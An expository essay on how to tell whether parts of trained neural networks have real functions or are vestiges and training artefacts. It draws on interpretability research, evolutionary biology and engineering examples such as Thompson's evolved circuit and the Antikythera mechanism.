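Gradient descent calculates a separate slope for each weight while holding all the others at their current values. Suppose the output is *y* = *ab*, the correct output is 2, and the weights start at *a* = 1 and *b* = 0. The slope of the squared error for *a* is 2(*ab* − 2)*b*, which is zero. Changing *a* would make no difference at that point, although the network can't produce a nonzero output without it. After one step of size 0.1, *b* is 0.4 and the slope for *a* is no longer zero.

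The credit a weight gets in training depends on the values of the other weights. A heart is likewise useless without blood vessels, and we don't conclude that hearts have no function. But natural selection can favour an animal because its heart as a whole works better, whereas nothing in the update formula treats an attention head or a circuit as a unit.

In plain gradient descent, a small step lowers the loss by about the step size times the sum of the squared slopes, one for each weight. A researcher could therefore add up the terms for all the weights in one head over the whole of training. The total would roughly measure how much the changes in that head had helped, but it wouldn't show what the head did that helped.

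Many different sets of weights also give exactly the same loss. In the last example, any *a* and *b* whose product is 2 work equally well. If the steps are very small, weights that start at (1, 0) end near (1.60, 1.25), while weights that start at (3, 0) end near (3.07, 0.65). The task explains why the product is 2, but *a* ends at 3.07 instead of 1.60 only because the weights started in a different place, so that difference has no function.

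### Do hard tasks leave only one way to succeed?

Trained networks may be more orderly than these examples suggest. Cao and Yamins (2021) argue in *Explanatory models in neuroscience* that the harder a task is, the fewer ways there are to do it. Many networks could distinguish two simple shapes on a plain grey background, but far fewer could sort photographs into a thousand kinds of object. If only a few designs work, we can predict quite a lot about a successful network from its task, however training produced the design.

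Their main evidence comes from the object-recognition network that Yamins and colleagues built. The team trained it on labelled pictures, without any measurements of brain activity, and then compared it with recordings from monkeys. Elber-Dorozko reports that its highest layer predicted about 48.5% of the variation in the responses of cells in the inferior temporal cortex, an area involved in recognising objects. This was about twice as much as the other models the team tested. An intermediate layer predicted about 51.7% of the variation in an intermediate visual area. Cao and Yamins think such a match would be an extraordinary coincidence unless the task had forced the network and the brain into similar solutions.

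On one definition, task A is harder than task B if everything that can do A can also do B. A then can't have more solutions than B, but its solutions needn't resemble one another. A task could rule out all but two of a million designs, and those two might have almost nothing in common. Elber-Dorozko's counterexample is chess, which is difficult, yet the chess computer Deep Blue apparently played it very differently from people.

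Cao and Yamins describe their approach as a heuristic. They don't claim every task has a unique solution, and they accept that a structure may be common because of historical accident, or because a species had few ways to change. They also distinguish systems that a process has *optimised* from systems that are *optimal*, so their argument doesn't depend on the strongest form of premise 2.

Cao and Yamins expect their approach to work best when a network is just large enough for its task, because spare capacity allows more solutions. But *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation* (2025) describes modern networks as having far more parameters than they would otherwise need, and argues that this redundancy helps gradient descent avoid getting stuck at poor solutions. If so, some parameters may have made the network easier to train without doing anything useful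 in the finished network.

The argument from hard tasks also implies that networks trained on the same task from different random starting weights should all contain the parts the task requires, while their idle parts should vary. Finding a part in every network would be useful evidence that the task requires it, but not proof, because networks with the same architecture and training data might also share idle parts.

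### Can interpretability do without the history?

Much interpretability research doesn't depend on any of these arguments. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) suggests testing whether damage to a component affects one ability but leaves others intact. Researchers can do this without knowing how the component got there. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) likewise defines the field by its search for causal explanations of how a network works. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024) refers to a network's "teleological function", but proposes to assess it by finding what the components contribute.

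If interpretability needs only causal roles, a part that contributes nothing has no function. But whether a part contributes depends on which ability we are explaining and which inputs we test. The weight *v*, for example, plays no role in the network's answers on the training examples, but it contributes to the network's errors when *x*₂ is 1.

Researchers also disagree about whether there is one correct way to divide up a network. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, think the best division depends on the researcher's aim, such as controlling the model's outputs or detecting deception. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network has a unique ideal explanation, and they judge an explanation by how closely its intermediate steps match the network's activity in each layer. Taken literally, this standard would count against an explanation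 that left out activity with no effect on the output, though Williams and colleagues' view implies that leaving it out could be right for some aims.

Causal roles may well be enough to describe a part that researchers have already tested, but they are less helpful for predicting what the rest of the network does. Suppose an attention head does nothing on sentences about Mary and John. If training shapes nearly every head to lower the loss, the head probably does something on other kinds of text, so it is worth continuing to look. But the head may have no function at all if training leaves many heads nearly unchanged.

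The details of training can help show whether a large weight is useful. In the two-weight network without weight decay, the idle weight keeps its full starting value, so its size is no evidence that it is useful. With decay and enough training, a weight that remains large probably does so because shrinking it would increase the loss.

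## How do leftovers of a system's history pass for design?

Weight decay removes useless weights slowly, so a trained network can still contain parts that stopped helping long before training ended. Animals and buildings contain such parts too. These leftovers make it harder to establish premise 4, that no other role or cause explains a part's structure equally well, because the other cause may lie in the past. Someone who sees only the finished system will naturally look for a present purpose.

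A **vestige** is a feature that has lost its original function. The human tailbone is the remnant of a tail. It is still useful because pelvic floor muscles attach to it, but anchoring muscles doesn't easily explain why it consists of several small vertebrae.

An **exaptation** is an old part with a new use. The gaps between the bones of a baby's skull look designed for birth because they let the head change shape, but this can't be why they first appeared. Darwin pointed out that young birds and reptiles have the gaps too, and they only have to get out of a broken egg. Selection may have adjusted the gaps since they first appeared.

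A **skeuomorph** is a form copied from an object made of an older material. Greek temples in the Doric style have a row of grooved stone blocks above the columns. According to the Roman architect Vitruvius, these imitate the boards that carpenters fixed over the cut ends of wooden beams. Archaeologists still argue about how much of the style came from timber, but if Vitruvius was right, an engineer could not discover why the blocks have grooves by studying the forces in the stone. Although the grooves had no structural purpose, they may well have had another, such as making the building look like a proper temple.

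In the last two examples, the evidence against the obvious purpose comes from other animals or earlier buildings. Researchers who study neural networks can get more direct evidence from **checkpoints**, which are copies of the network itself that can be saved during training.

### The case against studying only the finished network

Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models learn, thinks researchers make too little use of checkpoints. In *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023), she recalls that Europeans once thought a small bird was honoured to find a cuckoo's egg in its nest. This fitted what they saw, because the bird fed the cuckoo chick more eagerly than it had fed its own. Saphra argues that it would have been hard to recognise that the bird was being tricked without considering how the cuckoo's behaviour evolved.

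She thinks explanations of trained networks can go wrong in the same way. A pattern inside the network might be a vestige, or a side effect of training that never did anything. It might also have been needed earlier for something else to develop, as simple light sensing was needed before complex eyes could develop.

Experiments on the finished network don't entirely solve this. When researchers overwrite part of a network, they put it into a state that may never have occurred in training, which alone may make it behave strangely. In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), Saphra imagines a neuron whose removal makes a model bad at French. The neuron might have little to do with French but interact strongly with the rest of the model.

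If a structure is responsible for an ability, she says, we might expect the two to arise together. She describes a language model that became much better at some difficult points of grammar immediately after a certain internal structure developed. The timing could still be a coincidence. But Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, report that the researchers also changed when the structure appeared, which confirmed that it helped cause the improvement.

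Checkpoints also helped Saphra avoid a mistake in her own work. Her team trained text classifiers repeatedly from different random starting points, and the finished networks fell into clusters that performed differently on new kinds of text. The team suspected that training runs had become stuck in different kinds of solution, but one cluster might just have been an earlier stage that slower runs would eventually leave. Looking at several checkpoints, they found that networks near the centre of either cluster became more firmly part of it as training went on, although some other networks did move to the better cluster.

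Saphra concedes that not every claim about a network needs evidence from its training. She writes that many organs had an obvious purpose even to ancient people: "eyes see, hearts pump blood, and brains are refrigerators." The last example is a joke about Aristotle's belief that the brain cooled the blood, and it suggests that an obvious purpose can still be wrong. Still, a researcher who studies only the finished network can establish that a neuron responds to a certain property, or that some information is available inside the network. Saphra also accepts that watching training can't replace experiments when the claim is about causes.

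Biderman and colleagues mention a correct prediction that Darwin made from structure alone. In 1862 he examined an orchid from Madagascar with a nectar tube nearly 30 cm long. He reasoned that something must pollinate it, and predicted a moth with a tongue long enough to reach the nectar. Others found the moth more than four decades later. Darwin didn't need the orchid's history to predict the moth, though he would have needed it to explain how the tube became so long.

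### Neurons that respond to one kind of picture

Networks that classify images usually contain neurons that respond much more strongly to one class than to the others. If a neuron is active mainly for cats, it is natural to think the network uses it to recognise cats.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested whether networks need such neurons. They measured a neuron's **class selectivity** as

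selectivity = (*A* − *B*) / (*A* + *B*),

where *A* is the neuron's average activity for its favourite class and *B* is its average activity for all the other classes. (They also added a tiny number to the bottom of the fraction, to avoid dividing by zero.) A neuron with an average activity of 3 for cats and 1 for everything else scores 0.5. A neuron that responds equally to every class scores 0, and one that responds only to cats scores 1.

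Earlier researchers had mostly ablated selective neurons after training, with conflicting results. Leavitt and Morcos saw two problems with this method. If several neurons do the same job, removing one may have little effect even though the job is important. Training has also already adjusted the rest of the network to the neuron's presence, so removing it can't show whether the network had to develop it.

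They instead changed what training rewarded, by adding selectivity to the loss:

loss = classification error − *α* × average selectivity

When *α* is negative, training penalises selectivity, and when *α* is positive, training promotes it. They left out the final layer, which has to be selective because its job is to name the class. For each value of *α*, they trained 20 networks from different random starting points. These are some of the results of penalising selectivity in three kinds of network:

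| Network | Pictures | Reduction in selectivity | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Tiny ImageNet | 1.6 times | rose from 51.6% to 53.6% |
| ResNet18 | Tiny ImageNet | 3 times | no detectable change |
| ResNet20 | CIFAR10 | 2.5 times | no detectable change |
| ResNet20 | CIFAR10 | 20 times | fell by about 2% |
| VGG16 | CIFAR10 | 10 times | fell by about 1% |

Promoting selectivity was much more harmful. In ResNet18, even the smallest reward for selectivity that was tested lowered accuracy significantly, and a strong one reduced accuracy to about 25%.

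Leavitt and Morcos also tested whether the penalised networks had lost their selectivity or simply spread it over several neurons. Two neurons could each respond to many classes, for example, while the difference between their activations responded only to cats. So Leavitt and Morcos looked for the most selective weighted combinations of neurons. The selectivity of these combinations also fell as the penalty increased, so the networks had not simply spread it out.

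In the Quanta interview, Saphra says that performance improves when researchers prevent these neurons from developing. That is true of ResNet18 with a moderate penalty, but the other two networks did about as well as before or slightly worse. It is safer to conclude that these networks had far more selectivity than they needed. A neuron with a low selectivity score may also still be informative, since it could help distinguish many classes without strongly favouring any of them.

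### Why did the selective neurons develop at all?

If a network can do without selective neurons, why does training keep producing them? Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, looked for an answer in the training history of a larger network, ResNet-50. They trained it on the ImageNet collection of pictures for 90 epochs, or full passes through the training pictures.

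Selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch. It then fell over the next few epochs in the early and middle layers, though not to zero, but stayed high throughout in the last group of layers.

The researchers also ablated neurons at different points in training, starting with the most selective. In the early and middle layers, this did more damage during the first few epochs than later, although one of the three groups of layers did not show the trend clearly. Removing random neurons did about the same damage at every stage, and always more than removing selective ones, so even at their peak the selective neurons were not the most important in those layers. In the last group of layers, removing selective neurons did more damage than removing random ones throughout training.

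Ranadive and colleagues then applied Leavitt and Morcos's penalty to the early and middle layers, at a strength of *α* = −20. When they applied it from the start, the network was less accurate throughout training. When they waited five epochs, it was almost as accurate as a normal network, and waiting just one epoch avoided most of the harm. They concluded that the selective neurons in a finished network's early and middle layers are vestiges of a brief period when they were useful.

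They suggested that, at the start of training, an early layer that crudely separated the classes could pass this information almost directly to the output, and that this shortcut was no longer necessary once the layers had begun to do different things. The early and late layers at first responded to pictures in very similar ways, which suggests that the network was doing something close to a single simple calculation.

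The evidence that these neurons stopped being important is stronger than the evidence that the network needed them at first. A penalty of this size could disrupt a barely trained network in ways other than reducing selectivity. Rewarding selectivity in the early epochs didn't help, and both the reward and the penalty temporarily made the network predict some classes too often. Applying the penalty from the beginning did no noticeable harm at *α* = −1, which may be why Leavitt and Morcos could penalise selectivity without hurting accuracy. When Ranadive and colleagues switched off the strong penalty after a few epochs, the network recovered over 20 or more epochs. So early selectivity may speed up learning without being necessary for it.

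Both sets of experiments used networks that classify pictures, so the results may not apply to language models. But they show how an observer could infer too much from a selective neuron in a middle layer. Such a neuron responds clearly, has an obvious connection to the task and, if Ranadive and colleagues are right, once helped the network. None of this shows that it is important in the finished network.

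### Attention heads that changed jobs

Large language models can often pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights. This is called **in-context learning**. For example, if the prompt contains the pairs "hot, cold" and "tall, short" and then the word "early", the model may continue with "late".

Catherine Olsson and colleagues argued in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that **induction heads**, attention heads that continue repeated sequences, play a major role in how language models learn from context. If a text has mentioned "Zorana Petrov" and "Zorana" comes up again, an induction head attends to the earlier "Petrov" and makes the model more likely to predict it. They noticed that these heads formed during training at about the same time as the model became better at using its context.

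Other researchers later found **function-vector heads**, whose output seems to carry a compact description of the task, such as "give the opposite". To identify them, a researcher can:

1. Average a head's output over many prompts for one task.
2. Write new prompts with the answers shuffled, so that the examples no longer show what the task is.
3. Replace the head's output on these prompts with the average from step 1, and measure how much more likely the right answer becomes.

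Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two kinds of head in 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They ablated up to 20% of the heads in each model by replacing their output with an average value. They then tested the models on 19 tasks they hadn't used to identify the function-vector heads.

Both kinds of head seemed to matter at first, because removing either hurt accuracy more than removing random heads did. Removing function-vector heads hurt it most. But heads that scored highly on one measure also tended to score fairly highly on the other, so when the researchers removed induction heads, they also removed some function-vector heads.

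Removing induction heads from models with more than a billion parameters, while sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads, did little more harm than removing heads at random. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still caused a large drop in performance. In the smallest model, removing either kind of head had similar effects.

Induction heads still matter by a different measure of in-context learning, which Olsson and colleagues had used: how much better the model predicts the 500th word or word fragment of a text than the 50th. Yin and Steinhardt found that, in models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads did more harm by this measure than removing function-vector heads, though the difference shrank in larger models. As in Cummins's definition, which heads have the causal-role function depends on which capacity we are trying to explain.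 This had been easy to miss because both capacities were called "in-context learning".

Yin and Steinhardt also examined eight checkpoints, or copies saved during training, from each of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads had first behaved like induction heads. Their induction scores fell as their function-vector scores rose, and no head changed from a function-vector head into an induction head.

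Yin and Steinhardt offered two explanations. The first is that induction is a stepping stone to a better mechanism, which then partly replaces it. This fits the one-way change from induction to function vectors, but not the function-vector heads that never had high induction scores. The second is that function-vector heads combine induction with other mechanisms, and only seem to stop doing induction because their attention is split among more tasks. If so, function-vector heads without much induction should matter less, but removing them did substantial damage. The researchers proposed removing induction heads during training to see whether function-vector heads still develop.

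If the first explanation is right, the change resembles an exaptation, though less of the original structure may survive. The gaps in a baby's skull are recognisably the same structure that reptiles have, whereas training can replace all the weights in an attention head. The old and new mechanisms might therefore have little in common except their location. To show that the new mechanism reuses the old one, researchers would have to find out which of the induction head's weights it still depends on.

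### Entries in a vocabulary that the model barely learned

Language models process text as **tokens**, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Engineers usually build the vocabulary first, with a program that repeatedly joins characters and fragments that often occur together in a large collection of text. They then train the model, and may use a different collection to do it. A string that is common in the first collection but almost absent from the second has its own place in the vocabulary but hardly ever appears in training.

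In 2023 Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins reported such **glitch tokens** in OpenAI's models. The best known is "SolidGoldMagikarp", the username of a frequent poster in a Reddit forum where people count upwards together. When they asked a model to repeat the name, it could return an unrelated word, such as "distribute". The program that built the vocabulary had probably processed text from the forum, while the text used to train the models contained little or none of it.

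This causes trouble because the numbers in a token's embedding start out random and, if the token never appears in the training text, keep their starting values, as the idle weight *v* did in the network with two weights. (Some models also use these numbers to predict the next token, and training then changes them somewhat, mostly by making the unseen token less likely.) When a user types the name, the model processes it with numbers that training never adjusted for reading it.

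GPT-2's vocabulary has only about 50,000 entries, so someone who found this username among them might reasonably assume that it was important to the model. It was probably included because it helped shorten the text used to build the vocabulary. But it isn't quite a vestige, because the model itself may never have had a use for it.

### A skull that nobody set out to draw

Two systems that do exactly the same thing can also have different parts because their histories differ. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes the position of a point and gives its colour, so running it on every point produces the whole picture. Researchers can also draw each neuron's activity as a picture to see how the skull builds up from one layer to the next.

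The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. The site showed a user 15 pictures, and the user picked one or more as parents. A program then made the next generation by changing the networks that produced the parents, sometimes adding neurons. Users had no set target and followed whatever looked interesting, and one of them eventually bred a picture of a skull.

Kumar and colleagues rearranged this network into ordinary layers without changing what it computed. They then used gradient descent to train a second network, with the same architecture but random starting weights, to reproduce the picture, and the two skulls look identical.

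In the Picbreeder network, left–right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to the outline, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the trained network, the layers contain an irregular patchwork, and the symmetry appears only at the output. Gradually changing some single weights in the Picbreeder network made the mouth open wider or one eye wink, while changing single weights in the trained network distorted the skull.

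The Picbreeder network's ancestors help explain its tidiness. Symmetrical pictures came first, then something like a face, and only later the skull, so the skull inherited its symmetry from pictures made when nobody was aiming for a skull. The other network was trained by gradient descent to draw the skull from the first step, yet it looks less designed. An engineer shown both networks would probably say that somebody had designed the Picbreeder network to draw a skull, with a part for each feature. The engineer would be right about what the parts do but wrong about why they are there.

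One objection is that the trained network might be just as orderly, but with features that are combinations of neurons instead of single neurons. To answer this, Kumar and colleagues looked at its main patterns of combined activity and changed many weights at once in random directions. The trained network still looked disorganised, while the Picbreeder skull still varied in sensible ways. This counts against the simplest version of the objection, though there are many other ways to combine neurons.

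It is also hard to say which part of the history made the difference, because the two networks differ in how the program changed them, whether they grew over time and whether there was a target. Kumar and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which the Picbreeder algorithm, given existing Picbreeder pictures as targets, produced networks with many more neurons and connections than the originals. This suggests that the lack of a target mattered more than the algorithm. Kumar and colleagues did not claim that gradient descent must produce disorganised networks.

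Sakana AI's *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* (2026) describes a newer version of Picbreeder in which AI models choose the pictures instead of people. The skull the models produced was less fragmented than one trained by gradient descent, but its features were less cleanly separated than those of the skull that people had bred. This also suggests that the route to a picture matters, and that human taste, which tends to favor symmetry, may have played a part.

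The argument's largest step is from these small networks to language models. Kumar and colleagues noted that GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but gave the wrong total for chickens, ducks and geese, which they took as evidence that it used separate mechanisms for the same sum. But a single mechanism that sometimes receives poor information from earlier layers could make the same mistake. GPT-4 got the total right, but they acknowledged that this doesn't settle how it adds, since the output of the trained skull network also looked perfect.

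### How common are leftovers?

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, followed features through the training of two Pythia models. They used a variant of the sparse autoencoder that learns one shared set of features for many checkpoints, and estimated how strongly each feature was present at each checkpoint.

The features followed two main patterns. Some were already in the random starting network. These weakened suddenly and recovered after about 128 steps, then gradually faded. Most others began to form after about 1,000 steps and, once formed, usually lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints.

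Of the 32 checkpoints, 11 came before step 1,000. A feature that formed at step 1,000 and survived to the end would therefore be present in only 21 of them, or about 66%. That figure therefore means that most of these features lasted nearly as long as they could have.

But a feature can outlast its function. Such a vestige would look like any other long-lived feature in these measurements, so researchers also have to test what a feature contributes at different stages to tell the two apart.

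*How a model got its weights* (Trott, 2026) describes a small study of this kind. Words such as "lamb" have different meanings in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". Trott and a colleague found attention heads that linked the ambiguous word to the word that settled its meaning, and ablated them at every checkpoint. Early in training, this made no difference because the models couldn't yet distinguish the meanings. Later, it made them worse at doing so, the reverse of what happened with the selective neurons in ResNet-50. But Trott doesn't call them "disambiguation heads", because some of the heads in the smaller models may simply attend to the previous word, which happened to be the right one in the test sentences.

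*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) observes that most interpretability research still treats a trained model as static. Biderman and colleagues cite the selective neurons as vestiges but don't estimate how common vestiges are. They also cite research by Curt Tigges and colleagues, who found that the method a model uses for a task stays fairly consistent during training while the components that carry it out change considerably. Each time one component takes over from another, the old one could become a vestige, acquire another use or fade away. Researchers have documented some of these histories, mostly in small or medium-sized networks, but the cases are too few and too selectively chosen for them to estimate what fraction of a typical network's parts are leftovers.

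## How do side effects of the manufacturing process pass for design?

A cheap plastic toy often has a thin raised line where a little plastic squeezed between the two halves of the mould. Someone who had never seen a mould might think the line stiffened the toy or helped a child to grip it. Unlike a vestige, the line never had a use. It is a **process artefact**, a feature produced by the way a thing was made, whether or not it does anything.

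Computer chips contain a less obvious example. Manufacturers polish each layer of a chip flat, but the polishing wears the surface unevenly if some areas have much more metal than others, so they fill the empty areas with pieces of metal that carry no signal. *Chemical Mechanical Planarization for Ta-based Superconducting Quantum Devices* (2023) describes a filler of tantalum squares 500 nanometres wide. Somebody who assumed that the squares help the chip calculate would be wrong, because their only purpose was to keep the surface even during polishing.

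Filler metal added for manufacturing can still affect the finished chip. *Physical Design Obfuscation of Hardware* (2019) explains that a changing voltage in one piece of metal can disturb a nearby wire. It also describes proposals to use the filler to protect a chip's design from attackers or to send hidden signals. Knowing that the manufacturing process produced a part may tell us why it is there, but we still have to find out what it does now.

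### Were the Antikythera gears too badly made to work?

The teeth of the Antikythera mechanism's gears are unevenly spaced. Mike Edmunds measured the errors in X-ray scans and calculated how inaccurate they would make the pointers. The Moon's pointer was the worst affected. A pin sliding in a slot makes this pointer speed up and slow down as the Moon does, but Edmunds found that the errors would have hidden this variation. He concluded that the mechanism was more of an educational display than an instrument for precise prediction.

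This infers a purpose from a flaw, so it matters whether the flaw was there originally. Szigety and Arenas (2025), in *The Impact of Triangular-Toothed Gears on the Functionality of the Antikythera Mechanism*, used a simulation to test whether gears with these errors could turn at all. They began with perfectly made triangular teeth, which make a gear speed up and slow down slightly as each tooth engages. This hardly affected the Moon pointer. Its error had a standard deviation of 0.6 degrees, whereas the pin and slot move it by up to about 6.5 degrees either way.

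They then added the errors that Edmunds had measured. A gear that turns about a point slightly off its centre moves alternately towards and away from its neighbour, so the teeth can jam or lose contact. In 30 simulations with the measured errors, 90% of the mechanisms jammed. The Moon's gears ran for an average of about 129 days of displayed time.

So either the device never worked, or its original errors were smaller than the measured ones. Szigety and Arenas preferred the second explanation. The gears spent about 2,000 years underwater, many are incomplete, and the scans may not show the tips of the teeth precisely. *Reconstructing the lost eclipse events of the Saros spiral* (2022) also warns that the surviving parts have shrunk and changed shape. Corrosion may therefore account for part of what looks like poor workmanship.

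Szigety and Arenas's argument also relies on a goal, because it assumes that nobody would build something so complicated that didn't work. That assumption seems reasonable, but their simulation also includes some guesses, such as how much of the error came from off-centre axles. Edmunds's conclusion might still hold. When Szigety and Arenas gave the gears roughly the largest errors that would still let them turn, the Moon pointer's error had a standard deviation of 9.5 degrees. This is larger than the effect of the pin and slot, although they thought such a device would have been good enough for its calculations.

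### The cells that weren't connected to anything

An observer can also dismiss a part as an accident when the system depends on it. A well-known example is in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996). Thompson used a chip whose cells software can rewire. Each cell performs a simple logical operation on signals from its four neighbours. He looked for an arrangement of a 10 × 10 corner of the chip that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, with a steady output of 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other.

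This would be easy with a clock to time the signal, but Thompson didn't provide one. A cell passes on a signal in less than five nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond, about 200,000 times as long. He searched for a design as follows:

1. Generate 50 random configurations, each described by 1,800 bits.
2. Load each one onto the real chip and play it five half-second bursts of each tone. Score it by how much its average output voltage differs between the tones.
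3. Keep the best configuration. Make 49 new ones by combining and randomly changing configurations, using the better ones more often.
4. Repeat for 5,000 generations.

The search took two to three weeks. None of the original 50 configurations could do the task at all, but after about 4,100 generations the best circuit did it without visible mistakes.

Thompson then tried to find out which cells mattered. He traced the wiring and found that only about half the cells and wires had any route to the output. Next, a program froze cells at constant values, one after another, and left each cell frozen unless performance fell. This left 32 cells in the working part of the circuit.

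However, Thompson could not freeze certain cells without making the circuit worse, even though they had no connected path to the output. Freezing one of them severely damaged performance, while freezing any of the others caused only stray pulses or a short delay. Popular accounts sometimes suggest, wrongly, that all of these cells were vital. Thompson suspected that the cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling, but he didn't establish which.

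Chip designers try to ensure that cells influence one another only through the wires. Thompson scored the configurations on a real chip, so the search could also keep configurations that relied on physical effects a wiring diagram leaves out. The best configuration also depended on the particular piece of silicon, and its score fell by about 7% when he moved it to another part of the same chip.

An engineer who knew that the design came from a random search would have had good reason to dismiss the unconnected cells as by-products of that search, but would have been wrong. But Thompson's test shows only that the cells affected how the circuit worked. Their settings might have arisen by chance, and the rest of the circuit might have come to depend on them later, much as protein A came to depend on protein B in constructive neutral evolution.

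The test, like ablation, could also miss a contribution that many parts share if the researcher disabled them one at a time. Freezing some cells in one corner did so little damage that the program couldn't detect it, but freezing all of them had a noticeable effect. Thompson had to watch the output on an oscilloscope for several minutes at a time to find the damage the program missed.

### Large numbers that the optimiser left behind

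In a neural network, the manufacturing process includes the training method, the starting weights and the fixed calculations that engineers build in. Most language models are **transformers**, which keep a list of numbers for each token. Each layer reads the list and adds to its numbers, and the running total is called the **residual stream**. Tim Dettmers reported that in large transformers, a few coordinates (positions in this list) hold values up to 20 times larger than those in any other.

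One natural question is what these coordinates represent. Another, which Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) asked in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, is why the large values are concentrated in single coordinates at all. The layers can mix the coordinates in any combination, so we could rotate the whole stream, much as we might redraw the grid on a map at a new angle, and adjust the weights to match. The network would give the same answers with completely different numbers in its coordinates. The stream in the model they studied had 1,280 coordinates, so a direction chosen without regard to them would typically have only about 3% of its length in each one.

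One possible explanation was the normalisation step, which keeps the numbers at a standard scale, but changing it didn't remove the large values from this 200-million-parameter model. Models trained with a fixed random rotation between the stream and the layers performed just as well without large values in the stream, so the network didn't need them there.

The main remaining explanation was Adam, the method that usually adjusts a transformer's weights. Plain gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its slope. Adam also divides each weight's step by a running estimate of how large that weight's slopes have been. If two weights have slopes of 10 and 0.1, plain gradient descent moves the first weight 100 times as far as the second, while Adam's first step moves both equally far. Rotating the coordinates changes Adam's step but not plain gradient descent's. Elhage and colleagues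 blamed Adam only provisionally, because they hadn't trained a model without it.

Caples and Neuhaus, in *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, ran this experiment on a model with 12 million parameters. They used excess kurtosis, which is zero for a bell curve, to measure how far extreme values dominated the stream. It rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near zero with gradient descent plus momentum. The second model took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. If its loss had stayed higher, it might have lacked large values only because it had learned less.

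Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, got a similar result with a larger model, although this time the network trained without Adam performed worse. To avoid this, they designed a version of Adam that works in rotated coordinates, which removed the large values without reducing performance. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) reports that changes to the architecture can also make the values much smaller, even in networks trained with Adam.

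None of this means that a finished network makes no use of its large coordinates. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, looked for coordinates in the last layer that were extreme on at least half of 50,000 passages. They set these to zero and measured how often the model still predicted the next token correctly:

| Model | Coordinates set to zero | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
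|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 14B | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% |
| Llama 8B | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% |
| Gemma 9B | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% |
| OPT 13B | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% |

Removing the same number of random coordinates never changed accuracy by more than 0.1%. When the researchers kept only Pythia's 36 extreme coordinates, the model mostly predicted common words such as "the" and "a". In most of the models, the extreme coordinates seem to push predictions towards frequent words, which is a sensible default.

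Most of these coordinates were not extreme in earlier layers, so they may have a different origin from those Elhage and colleagues studied. But the two findings are compatible. A network can benefit from *some* direction that favours common words, and that direction lies along a single coordinate because of Adam. *S2D* (2026) similarly argues that the dominant directions in a network's weights carry meaning, but that their extreme sizes are mostly artefacts of the optimiser.

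### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

Researchers call a neuron **polysemantic** if it responds to several unrelated features, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is that sharing neurons saves space in the network. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Nelson Elhage and other researchers, trained small networks to store more features than they had neurons. When each feature was present only rarely, the networks packed several into the same neurons. Two features that rarely occur together can share a neuron with little risk of confusion, so the sharing is useful.

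In *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (2023), Victor Lecomte, Kushal Thaman and colleagues tested whether features also share neurons when there are enough for each to have its own. They trained simple networks to copy their input through a middle layer with at least as many neurons as features. Some neurons still ended up representing two features.

The random starting weights explain why. At first, each feature has a small weight on every neuron. The researchers added a penalty on activity in the middle layer, which favoured representing each feature with one neuron. The neuron that started with the largest weight for a feature usually won, and sometimes the same neuron won for two features. With *n* features and *m* neurons, the expected number of such coincidences is about

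*n*(*n* − 1) / 2*m*.

For 100 features and 1,000 neurons, that is about five pairs.

Training can separate two features that share a neuron if they interfere with each other, but sometimes they don't. If one feature makes the neuron's value positive and the other makes it negative, the sign distinguishes them, so the loss doesn't favor separating them. Lecomte and colleagues found that some kinds of random noise in the neurons' activity could also produce accidental sharing.

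The experiment shows that polysemantic neurons aren't proof of a shortage of space, but a shortage may still matter in language models, which probably represent far more features than they have neurons. Retraining from new random weights wouldn't settle why a given neuron is polysemantic, because either kind of sharing could pair up different features each time. Adding neurons would be more informative, because the formula predicts that doubling their number only halves the number of accidental pairs, while sharing caused by a lack of space should stop once there is enough. Nobody has established what proportion of the polysemantic neurons in a large language model are accidental.

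### Why do so many heads attend to the first token?

In many language models, most attention heads give a large share of their attention to the first token of the text, whatever it is, and often it is just a start marker. Kaul and colleagues found that the first token received the most attention in up to 98% of cases. Researchers call such a token an **attention sink**. These models only pass information forwards, so the first token can't contain any information about later ones, and somebody who guessed that its purpose was to store a summary of the text would be wrong.

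The explanation starts with the **softmax**, the formula that turns a head's scores *x* into shares of attention:

share of token *i* = exp(*x*ᵢ) / Σ exp(*x*ⱼ)

An attention head's weights always add up to 1, so a head that attends to apostrophes must attend to something else when there are none. The first token is a convenient target because it is the only one that every token can attend to.

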